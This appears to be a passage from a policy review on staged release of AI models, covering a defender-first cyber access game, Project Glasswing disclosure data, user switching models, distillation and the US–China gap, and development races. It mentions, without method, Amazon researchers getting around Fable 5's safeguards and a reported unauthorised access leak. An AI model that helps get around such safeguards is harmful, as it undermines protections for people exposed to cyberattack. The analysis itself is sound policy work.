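Giving the attacker and defender each new model at the same time barely helps the defender. Attack frequency, the share of rounds in which the attacker strikes, still rises from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender having more steps to complete, but the average times calculated from their table suggest another cause.

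| Model that both sides have | Rounds until the attacker has an exploit | Rounds until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

With the two oldest models, the defender ships its patch first on average, despite having more steps. The attacker overtakes the defender with later models because the panel's estimated success rate for building exploits rises more than sixfold from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while the rates for writing and testing patches rise just over threefold. The case for a window therefore depends partly on the panel's judgement that AI has helped attackers more than defenders. It also depends on how fast users install patches, because better AI doesn't shorten the nine weeks this takes in the game.

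### How long the window should be

For the release of Mythos Preview with two flaws, the lab's best window is 24 rounds, or 168 days. Compared with an immediate public release, it raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Subtracting the lab's delay penalty of 1.2 leaves a net gain of 2.28. Keeping the attacker one model behind for the whole game would raise welfare by 3.75, so the first 24 weeks provide over 90 percent of the possible benefit.

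Landolt and colleagues also tested whether early access remains best when the success rates change. For each new model, they drew 150 sets of rates from the range of the panel's answers and used them to solve a version of the game with one flaw.

| New model (previous model) | Draws in which early access is best | Median window in weeks (10th–90th percentile) | Average reduction in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
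| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 (8–36) | 41% |
| Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 (9–25) | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 (2–15) | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 (9–15) | 23% |

The decision to give defenders early access is much more stable than the length of the window. For Mythos Preview, the best window is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two. The number of flaws matters so much because each side in the game can work on only one at a time. The calculations become too large with more than three flaws. Real defenders work on many at once, and Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public release. The game's defender would need at least four rounds for each of those flaws, or about 21 years in total. The 24-week figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a real window should last.

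The game is more useful for showing where defenders need help. Success rates for writing and testing patches affected the defender's welfare and the attacker's success the most. If users installed patches in about two weeks instead of nine, attackers would gain almost nothing by reverse-engineering them.

### What happened during Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave different defenders very different head starts. Mosk notes that many launch partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April. IBM announced that it had joined on 19 May, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, a week before it released Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. Some organisations that Anthropic considered critical therefore had one week with Mythos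 Preview before the public release, while many launch partners had well over nine.

A 24-week window would have lasted until 22 September, 15 weeks after Anthropic ended early access on 9 June. In the game, the attacker gets everything the defender has when the window closes. In reality, selected defenders kept the less restricted Mythos 5, and with it some of their advantage, so the gap does not mean that Anthropic ended early access 15 weeks too soon.

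Landolt and colleagues describe Glasswing as an example of the strategy they recommend based on their game. The resemblance is weak evidence for the game, because Anthropic had other reasons to wait, including unfinished safeguards. The panel's evidence also included published evaluations of Mythos Preview, so the game did not predict the programme in advance. Mozilla's repairs show that a defender can make good use of early access, but not how many attacks they prevented.

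Mosk provides better evidence by using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group. The affected group is the 12 launch partners and IBM. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from all its models. For each month from October 2025 to September 2026, Mosk counted the flaws in each firm's products that became public.

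Before the launch, each Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month. After the launch, this number rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more flaws a month per firm. The number of high-impact flaws rose more, to about two and a half times its earlier level. The number of published flaws found by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32. Vendors took no longer than before to fix the flaws reported to them, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent.

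The comparison assumes that disclosures in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. A test using a false start date one year earlier found no effect, which supports the assumption. But when Mosk used 26 large non-Chinese firms as the comparison group and ended the analysis period in May, before any of them could have joined, the estimated increase was only about 40 percent and much less certain. The earlier cutoff may explain part of the difference, since the largest increases came from June onwards.

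Timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the window. More than half of Mosk's six-month period after the launch came after the release of Fable 5, which Chinese firms could not use either. The 120 percent estimate therefore combines the effect of early access with the effect of having any access to Anthropic's models.

Independent researchers, who often earn rewards for reporting flaws, also responded. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in the software of other firms outside China. Some of this decline may have begun before the launch. If the researchers moved because of the programme, the programme also helped firms that had no access to the model. A game with one attacker and one defender leaves out this benefit.

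The effect on attacks is harder to assess. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication started at 1.4 percent and fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws stayed the same: of the flaws the Glasswing firms published each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch. The share fell because the firms published many more flaws that attackers were not using.

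Landolt and colleagues predict about 20 percent fewer attacks with a 24-week window than with an immediate release. Mosk's data cannot test this prediction because they can rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms, but not a moderate rise or fall. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed many of the exploits they used between April and September, so any reduction may take longer to appear.

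Fixing flaws may now be a bigger constraint than finding them. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still unpublished. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. The two figures cover different sets of organisations and software, but the gap suggests that defenders may need a long time to deal with the flaws the model finds. Mosk's estimate also does not measure whether users installed the patches, which is the slowest stage in the game.

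### When faster repair makes attackers hurry

*The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that defenders work at the same rate however long the window is. This may be wrong, because Arora and colleagues showed that a vendor that bears only part of the losses may use extra time to put off the work. A government could respond by making defenders pay for more of the harm that attacks cause. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) asks how much liability to combine with a window.

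In Gans's model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Greater liability makes the bank work harder, but the attacker expects these repairs and hurries to find a flaw first. The bank may then spend more on extra work than that work saves in expected harm. It can therefore be best to hold the bank liable for only part of the harm, even when it also gets early access.

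The following invented numbers, in millions of dollars, illustrate the argument.

| Window | Liability | Bank's spending | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Half | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Short | Full | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Long | Half | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Long | Full | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Under the short window, full liability costs the bank an extra $3 million but reduces harm by only $2 million, because the attacker hurries. Under the long window, the bank can make most of its repairs while the attacker is still waiting for the model, so the same $3 million prevents $4 million of harm and full liability is better. But if the longer delay costs other users more than $5 million, the best choice is the short window with half liability.

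Gans reaches the same general conclusions when the bank's initial exposure to attack is small. With a longer window, the best level of liability is the same or higher, and with a long enough window, full liability is best. If wider access is very valuable to other users, a shorter window with weaker liability can be better. A government that chose the window first and then set liability without reconsidering the window could therefore get both wrong.

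Gans also finds that when AI makes both attackers and defenders better at searching, staged access becomes the best policy in more situations, but the best window does not necessarily get longer. Landolt and colleagues find that a bigger jump in capability does lengthen the window. In their analysis, a bigger jump leaves the attacker further behind, and the attacker cannot search harder in response.

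Repairs might also discourage attackers. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who commits to a level of discovery and repair before the attacker decides how much effort to put into searching. Better defence lowers the attacker's expected return, and the paper examines how much is needed to deter an attack. A criminal gang with many possible targets might leave a well-defended bank alone, while a spy agency that wants one particular bank's records might hurry to attack before the repairs are finished.

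Nobody yet has the data to say which response is more common. Researchers could check whether attackers exploit flaws sooner after publication when defenders have better tools. But Mosk found only five flaws from the launch period in Glasswing firms' products that attackers first exploited within 90 days after publication, which is too few to estimate a change in speed.

### How the inputs affect the case for a window

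*The Oracle's Gambit* took its success rates from five personas, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, including a malware specialist, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona used the models' test results to estimate the weekly chance that each step would succeed. The results came from tests of complete tasks, which do not measure those chances directly.

The personas' estimate for building an exploit with Opus 4.6 was 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the true rate is 0.18, an attacker with Opus 4.6 needs 10.1 rounds instead of 11.7, and the defender's average lead disappears. All five personas were based on GPT-5.1, so they may also share its mistakes. Landolt and colleagues drew each rate independently, so an overestimate for one step could offset an underestimate for another. If GPT-5.1's estimates for the attacking steps were all wrong in the same direction, the results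 understate the uncertainty. The figures of 80 to 95 percent are therefore not the probability that early access is the right policy.

Researchers could replace some of these estimates with measurements. In the game, a defender with Mythos Preview takes about 48 days on average to ship a patch after finding a flaw. Mosk measured the time between a vendor reserving an official number for a flaw and publishing it. The median for the Glasswing firms fell from 75 days to 22 after they got access. This suggests that defenders may be faster than the panel thought, although a vendor that finds a flaw itself may not reserve a number until the patch is ready. Launch partners could settle the question by sharing the dates on which they found, patched and tested each flaw.

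The game also assumes that the attacker cannot get better AI until the window ends. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after the Glasswing announcement. In a test with 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. OpenAI restricted dangerous cyber requests in the public version, so attackers may not have been able to get this performance. Yet even if another model closed only a quarter of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in finding flaws and building exploits, the attacker would need 10.0 rounds and would again be slightly ahead of the defender on average.

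Anthropic expected comparable capabilities to spread within six to eighteen months, according to the Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026). A 24-week window would end just before the six-month mark. But if rivals' models arrive gradually, defenders will lose much of their lead before the window closes, and its last weeks will be worth less than the game implies.

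A leak would have a similar effect. On the day of the launch, a group on a private Discord channel reportedly got access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's outside suppliers, according to City AM's *Why Mythos could destroy Britain's banking industry*. Suppose there is a probability p that the attacker gets the model at the start. The defender then gets no benefit from the window, but the lab still pays for the delay. With the numbers from the game, a 24-week window is better than immediate release only if

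(1 − p) × 3.48 > 24 × 0.05

or p is below about 66 percent. If each week of delay costs twice as much, p has to be below 31 percent. This calculation treats all attackers as one, so it exaggerates the damage from a leak that reaches only a few people. It may also understate how likely a leak is under a longer window or a larger programme, since each extra week and each extra partner gives attackers another chance to get the model.

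## How users and rival developers respond to restricted access

Most people affected by a release rule are ordinary users, not attackers or defenders of critical software. If a developer restricts a model, these users can accept the restrictions, switch to another model or do without. Rival developers also respond, and users who switch often choose a rival's model.

### A choice between three options

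Economists study this kind of switching with discrete-choice models, in which each person picks one option from a short list. Suppose users can choose monitored access to a hosted model, unmonitored use of open weights, or no AI at all. The value of option j to user i is

U_ij = V_j + ε_ij

where V_j is the option's average value, after subtracting its price and inconvenience, and ε_ij is the user's personal taste for it. The analyst sees V_j at best and treats ε_ij as random. If the tastes are independent across options and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the share of users who choose option j is

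share_j = exp(V_j) / Σ exp(V_k)

where the sum runs over all the options. This is the logit model. Only differences in value matter, so the analyst can set the value of no use to 0. An option worth 1 more than another attracts about 2.72 times as many users.

In the following example, with invented values, a restriction such as an identity check lowers the value of monitored access by 1.

| Option | Value before | Share before | Value after | Share after |
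|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored access | 2 | 66.5% | 1 | 42.2% |
| Unmonitored open weights | 1 | 24.5% | 1 | 42.2% |
| No use | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 15.5% |

The restriction reduces overall AI use but raises unmonitored use by almost three-quarters. About 24 of every 100 users leave monitored access. Of these, 18 move to open weights and 6 or 7 stop using AI.

The net effect of the restriction depends on how dangerous each kind of use is. About 73 percent of users who leave go to open weights. If the harm per user in each channel stays constant, the restriction reduces total harm only if an average monitored user does at least 73 percent as much harm as an average unmonitored one. Reasonably effective monitoring would probably keep harm from monitored users below that level. The restriction could still be worthwhile if it made the remaining monitored use much safer.

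### What the logit formula assumes about switching

The 73 percent figure comes from the logit formula, not from evidence about where users go. In a logit model, people who leave one option move to the others in proportion to those options' existing shares, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Before the restriction, 2.72 times as many people used open weights as used nothing, so under the formula open weights gain 2.72 times as many of the people who leave.

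Real users may switch at very different rates. A software company that has built AI into its products would almost certainly look for another model, whereas someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays might stop using one. The unmonitored share would reach 47.6 percent if 95 percent of those who left monitored access moved to open weights, and 29.3 percent if only 20 percent did.

The formula also overstates the combined share of near-identical models. If someone published an exact copy of the existing open-weight model, we would expect the two to split its 24.5 percent share. The logit formula instead gives them 39.3 percent together and cuts monitored access from 66.5 to 53.4 percent, because it assumes that users' tastes for the two models are unrelated. An analyst who listed every open-weight model separately would therefore overestimate how many users switch to them after a restriction.

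A nested logit model reduces the problem by grouping similar options, so that users switch more readily within a group than between groups. A mixed logit model lets values differ between users, which matters for release rules because attackers probably value the absence of monitoring more than other people do. If attackers value open weights at 2 and monitored access at 1, 66.5 percent of them use open weights before the restriction and 78.7 percent do afterwards. Their unmonitored use rises by 12 percentage points, compared with 18 for ordinary users. Most of the people who switch are then harmless, and the 73 percent threshold is the wrong test. But the share of attackers the developer can monitor also falls by more than half, from 24.5 to 10.7 percent.

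To estimate these models, an analyst needs data on users changing channels when a price, a rule or the list of options changes. Developers of hosted models have logs of which users leave, but not of where they go. The models also have to include every option available to users. Users can reach a blocked service through a tool that hides their location, as some Italians did in 2023, and a three-option model would record them as having switched or stopped.

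### When changing costs steers users

Policy analysts have mostly studied the supply of AI, through export restrictions, licences and controls on chips. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) instead presents a formal model of how organisations and individuals choose between governed channels, which society can monitor, and ungoverned ones, according to their relative costs. By changing those costs, a policy can steer users towards governed channels, have little effect, or speed up uncontrolled proliferation.

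The logit example can produce all three results. Each policy below changes a value by 1.

| Policy | Monitored | Unmonitored | No use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Make monitored access worse | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% |
| Make both kinds of access worse | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Make open weights worse | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Make monitored access better | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |

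A tax on computing might make both kinds of access worse. It would cut unmonitored use only slightly and would mainly lead more people to give up AI. Improving monitored access, perhaps with lower prices or fewer mistaken refusals, cuts unmonitored use nearly as much as making open weights worse does. It also increases total use, so it would be a poor choice if monitored use were itself dangerous.

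The risk that a restriction will backfire grows with the quality of the ungoverned option. If open weights had a value of −1 instead of 1, the restriction on monitored access would raise their share only from 4.2 to 9.0 percent, and most users who left monitored access would stop using AI. Open weights are now much better than that for many purposes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch measures this lag with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, so it does not show how much worse a hospital or a law firm would find the open model. Users also need their own hardware or a hosting service to run the open model.

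### Why controls weaken over time

The ungoverned option improves over time even when the rules don't change. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a second RAND study, models what happens after a developer demonstrates a new capability. Better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge make the capability cheaper to reproduce. In the model, each actor acquires it when its value to them exceeds the cost, so more actors want it as the cost falls. A regime that tolerates access for only a few actors must therefore restrain a growing number of others, and may eventually be unable to do so.

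An example with invented numbers shows what a control can achieve. Suppose one actor would pay up to $100 million for a capability, ten would pay up to $10 million, a hundred up to $1 million and a thousand up to $100,000. The capability initially costs $100 million, and its cost falls tenfold each year. A control, such as a ban on exporting chips, multiplies the cost by ten.

| Year | Cost without the control | Actors who buy without the control | Actors who buy with it |
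|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | $10 million | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | $1 million | 111 | 11 |
| 3 | $100,000 | 1,111 | 111 |

The control always delays access by one year. In general, if the cost falls at a continuous rate g per year and a control multiplies it by m, the control delays access by ln(m)/g years, regardless of how much the actors value the capability. If costs fell twice as fast, the same control would delay access by six months.

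Suppose also that the authorities can monitor at most 50 actors. They fall behind in year 2 without the control and in year 3 with it. They would keep up for longer if the cost of monitoring rose slowly with the number of actors, for instance because a check at a few cloud companies covered thousands of customers. Sytsma recommends investing in this kind of enforcement and using the time to build defences further downstream. These would focus on the other things an actor needs to turn the capability into harm, which may stay scarce after the models become common. For a biological weapon, that might mean laboratory supplies.

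Sytsma's argument is another reason to doubt the constant acquisition rate in Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, since falling costs would make the rate rise. It is also a reason to look first at actors whose budgets are close to the price of acquisition. A control that raises that price from $10 million to $100 million stops a criminal group with $10 million to spend, but not a state willing to pay $100 million.

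### How far behind Chinese developers are

Rival developers are the ones who lower the cost of a capability for everyone else. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so the effect of a rule that delays American releases depends on how those companies respond.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put together an estimate from work by Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

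| Quantity | Figure | Origin | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best public models | About 7 months | Epoch AI | Measured from benchmark scores |
| American computing power relative to Chinese | About 16 times | IFP | Estimated |
| Lead that computing power alone would give | About 13 months | IFP | Inferred from how capabilities have grown with computing power |
| Part of the lead recovered by distillation | About 6.5 months | IFP | Calibrated on limited evidence, including experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek |

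Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. ChinaTalk adds 6.5 months to the measured gap of about seven months and concludes that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones if they could not follow them closely.

The figures are consistent if a lead grows with the logarithm of computing power. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds 13/4 = 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips, which is how 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes IFP's result.

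The seven-month gap is the only one of these numbers that is close to a direct measurement. Epoch AI found that since 2023 the gap had averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Other measures give different results. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute had put the gap at around six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute's mid-2026 range of four to seven months covers open-weight models and cyber tasks. An expert told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint American and British assessment placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

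Epoch AI dates models by their public release. The newsletter ChinaTalk judges that this understates the American lead by about two months, because American developers often keep their best models in-house for longer. That correction is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If the real gap is nine months, and computing power alone would produce a gap of 13, then distillation and all other copying have narrowed it by only four months. Yet ChinaTalk suspects that copying is worth more than 6.5 months. Both estimates could be right only if Chinese developers, without copying, would lag further behind than their computing power suggests.

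The gap is also a backward-looking measure. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. If Chinese developers progress at 80 percent of the American pace, they will take almost nine months to cover a seven-month gap. An analyst deciding how long a defender-first window will last needs this longer figure, which is a forecast.

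### What distillation is worth

Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The message count doesn't measure how much the firms gained.

Distillation can greatly improve particular skills. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviews wider evidence, including a comparison in which DeepSeek-R1 was distilled into other models. This helped as much as increasing their initial training several-fold on a science test, and by multiple orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. Olmo 3 beat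 the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, although distillation was only part of its training.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a lab get several times more out of its computing power. In the logarithmic calculation above, a twofold gain would be worth 3.3 months and a sixfold gain 8.4 months. IFP's 6.5 months is a reasonable middle value, but the evidence doesn't establish an exact figure. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft starts from a smaller gap of three to six months and also estimates that it could almost double without distillation.

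Critics of these estimates argue that distillation provides only part of what a model needs. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point. The large gains then come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that a computer can check and learns from its successes. Chinese developers have to do the reinforcement learning themselves. Epoch AI makes a similar point and adds that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use. If they do, the measured gap of seven months is too small, and so is the gap an analyst would predict without distillation.

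The benefits of distillation are also uneven across skills. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls them "jagged". They are greatest for skills that a lab has not yet built its own training for. Chinese labs may have relied on distillation most for coding. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million Chinese exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, and concentrated on coding by AI agents. Customers can see an agent's edits and test runs even when the developer hides the model's reasoning. An estimate of the benefits averaged over all skills could therefore be too low for the cyber capabilities that a defender-first window is meant to control.

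### What a release delay would do to the gap

In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving customers one by one. The commentator Andrew Curran predicted that if every American release went this way, Chinese developers would immediately start closing a gap of roughly nine months. The writer thezvi calculated in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that a two-month delay would reduce the nine-month gap to seven. ChinaTalk expects the opposite, because a delay also deprives Chinese developers of new models to learn from.

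They disagree about how many months Chinese developers lose for each month that American developers hold a model back. Call this number φ. If the delay is D months and American labs keep developing at their usual speed, then, starting from a gap of seven months,

lead of American public models = 7 − D + φD
lead of the best unreleased American models = 7 + φD

Thezvi's subtraction sets φ, the share of a delay that carries over to Chinese developers, to 0. ChinaTalk's example sets it near 1, because a six-month delay sets Chinese developers back about six months. A delay can't set them back by more than the time they gain from copying, which IFP estimates at 6.5 months, so φD is at most 6.5 months. Each cell in the table gives two leads in months, first for public models and then for unreleased ones.

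| Extra delay | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 and 7 | 6 and 8 | 7 and 9 |
| 6 months | 1 and 7 | 4 and 10 | 7 and 13 |
| 12 months | −5 and 7 | 1 and 13 | 1.5 and 13.5 |

The choice of φ makes little difference for a two-month delay. With a six-month delay, American public models could keep their whole lead or nearly lose it, depending on φ. A 12-month delay would nearly eliminate the public lead even if φ were 1, because by then the delay would have set Chinese developers back as much as it could, and they would be advancing on their own.

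Part of the disagreement is about which lead matters. A company choosing a chatbot compares public models, but a government worried about military power may care more about unreleased ones, and that lead does not shrink at any value of φ in the table. Slowing development itself can shrink it. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. This is correct if φ is 0, when a seven-month slowdown uses up a seven-month lead. If φ is 0.5 or more, the same lead lasts for about 13.5 months of slowdown.

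φ probably also changes over time. When a delay begins, Chinese developers still have the last American models to learn from, and a new training run can take months. They might therefore gain on American public models at first, as Curran predicts, and lose ground later.

### Evidence about dependence

Nobody has measured φ. The most obvious evidence is that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind for years, but this fits two explanations. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* reads the steady lag as a sign of a regular cycle of copying. Epoch AI suspects the lag has been steady because the ratio of American to Chinese computing power has been fairly steady too. This is an identification problem, because an analyst with only the record of gaps cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

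A change that affected copying but not computing power would help. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests the new measures have cut the data collected by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. If φ is high, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow from between three and six months to as many as nine. But the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. An analyst therefore could not tell from a wider gap alone which restriction had caused it.

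Comparing Chinese companies could separate the two. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly argued that distillation could keep closing the gap with those companies but would make it hard to overtake them. An analyst could use difference-in-differences to compare ByteDance with companies that continued distilling. ByteDance is much larger than most of them, so the analyst would have to check that all the companies had been progressing at similar rates before the ban and that the new chip rules affected them equally.

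Even a good estimate of φ from past data might not hold under a new rule, because labs may change their behaviour in response (the Lucas critique). Beren, whose own company distils models, suspects that Chinese labs distil mainly because it is far cheaper and easier than paying people to write training data. China has plenty of experts who could write that data, and a standing rule might give labs a reason to hire them, which would lower φ. Labs could also find new ways to distil. ChinaTalk describes a large grey market in resold access to Claude, and research in which a model reconstructed plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

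A delay doesn't stop every kind of copying. When a developer announces a withheld model, rivals learn that its capabilities are possible, and researchers still change jobs and gossip. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Epoch AI doubts that such copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, partly because large labs copy small ones too.

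User behavior also depends on φ. Suppose a delay lowers the value of monitored American models by 1 in the logit example. If φ is 0, open weights keep their value and unmonitored use rises from 24.5 to 42.2 percent. If φ is 1, open weights lose the same amount of value and unmonitored use falls to 21.2 percent. An analyst who modelled users and rivals separately could therefore be wrong about whether a delay raises or lowers unmonitored use.

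### Races between developers

Rivals may also slow down because they have less reason to hurry. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Being first is very valuable, but a catastrophe hurts every firm, whoever causes it. They find that when more firms enter the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

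A much simpler contest, with invented payoffs, shows how this can happen. A firm that puts a share x of its resources into speed wins with a probability equal to its share of all the firms' speed. If it wins, it causes a catastrophe with probability x. A winner that avoids catastrophe gains 1, and in a catastrophe every firm loses 1. A firm's expected payoff is

chance of winning × (1 − x) − overall chance of catastrophe

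With n identical firms, the equilibrium is x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

With four firms, each expects to lose by racing, but none gains by leaving. A firm that left would have no chance of the prize and would still face a 25 percent chance of catastrophe from the other three, so its expected payoff would be −0.25. Dziuda gives the same explanation for why firms might keep racing when the expected value of reaching the goal has become negative.

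A credible commitment by one firm changes the others' best choices. Suppose one of two firms binds itself to spend only 10 percent on speed. The other can then be slower and still have a good chance of winning, so it cuts its share from 20 to about 15 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 20 to 13 percent. The committed firm's payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22 and its rival's from 0.20 to 0.38. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that such a commitment can leave every firm better off.

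The commitment has to be hard to reverse. Once the rival has slowed to 15 percent, the first firm could raise its payoff from 0.22 to 0.27 by going back to 18 percent. A rival that foresees this will not slow down as much. A public promise that a company can amend when it likes is therefore less effective than a law or a contract with penalties. This may be one reason for some companies to support regulation that binds the whole industry, as Bueno de Mesquita suggests.

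Other policies have less predictable effects in the researchers' model. Limiting firms' computing power does not always help, because when there are few firms, extra resources may let them spend more on safety as well as on new capabilities. A publicly funded project that puts safety first can encourage private firms to be more cautious. These are theoretical results about incentives, not estimates of how much any actual company would slow down.

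Firms can still race to develop models even if they must delay releasing them. A release delay reduces the incentive to race only if it makes finishing first less valuable. In the two-firm contest, halving the prize would cut each firm's spending on speed from 20 percent to 14 percent. But a delay that applies equally to every firm leaves the winner's head start intact and might not reduce the prize at all. A delay that applies only to American firms shortens their head start over Chinese firms if φ is below 1. That could weaken American firms' incentive to race while giving Chinese firms a better chance of finishing first.

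## What two sudden losses of access revealed

When a developer withholds a model, the public loses whatever people would have done with it, and analysts usually have to assume how large that loss is. But twice, government action suddenly cut off people who were already using an AI system. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and a US order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Researchers have studied both events with difference-in-differences, the method Mosk used for Project Glasswing.

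### How the method works

Suppose that programmers who use a certain model get 94 percent of their code accepted in May. They lose the model in June, and the figure falls to 91 percent. Programmers who never used the model go from 92 to 90 percent over the same months. All these figures are invented. The estimated effect of losing the model is

(91 − 94) − (90 − 92) = −1 percentage point

The users' rate fell by 3 points. Other programmers' rates fell by 2 points even though they had not lost access, perhaps because June has more holidays. The analyst therefore assumes that the users' rate would have fallen by 2 points anyway.

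This step relies on the parallel-trends assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had lost the model. The groups can start at different levels, as they do here. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the users in June without the loss. Researchers instead check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts before the loss, or run a placebo test, which applies the same method to two periods with no relevant change between them. A result far from zero casts doubt on the assumption. Even if the result is reassuringly close to zero, some other event could still have affected one group on the same date as the loss.

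The method is more credible when the loss of access is outside the programmers' control. If programmers choose their own models, they may save the strongest one for the hardest jobs, and it may look worse than a weaker model used for easier work.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The US order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed online. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, a reason unrelated to how productive the model's users were. Access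 returned on 1 July.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension to estimate what programmers lost. The data come from GitHub, where programmers store code and propose changes to it. A proposed change is called a pull request, and accepting it is called merging. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a line crediting the model that helped, so Hua could see which model people used. The affected group is 297 developers who credited Fable 5 at least once during its first three days. The comparison group is 8,908 developers who credited an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but not Fable 5.

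The table shows what happened in the affected group. The middle column covers only pull requests that credited Claude, and the last column covers everything the group submitted.

| Period in 2026 | Share naming Fable 5 | Merged within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 9 June, before release | – | 92.7% |
| 9 to 12 June, available | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| 15 to 30 June, suspended | 0.9% | 91.8% |
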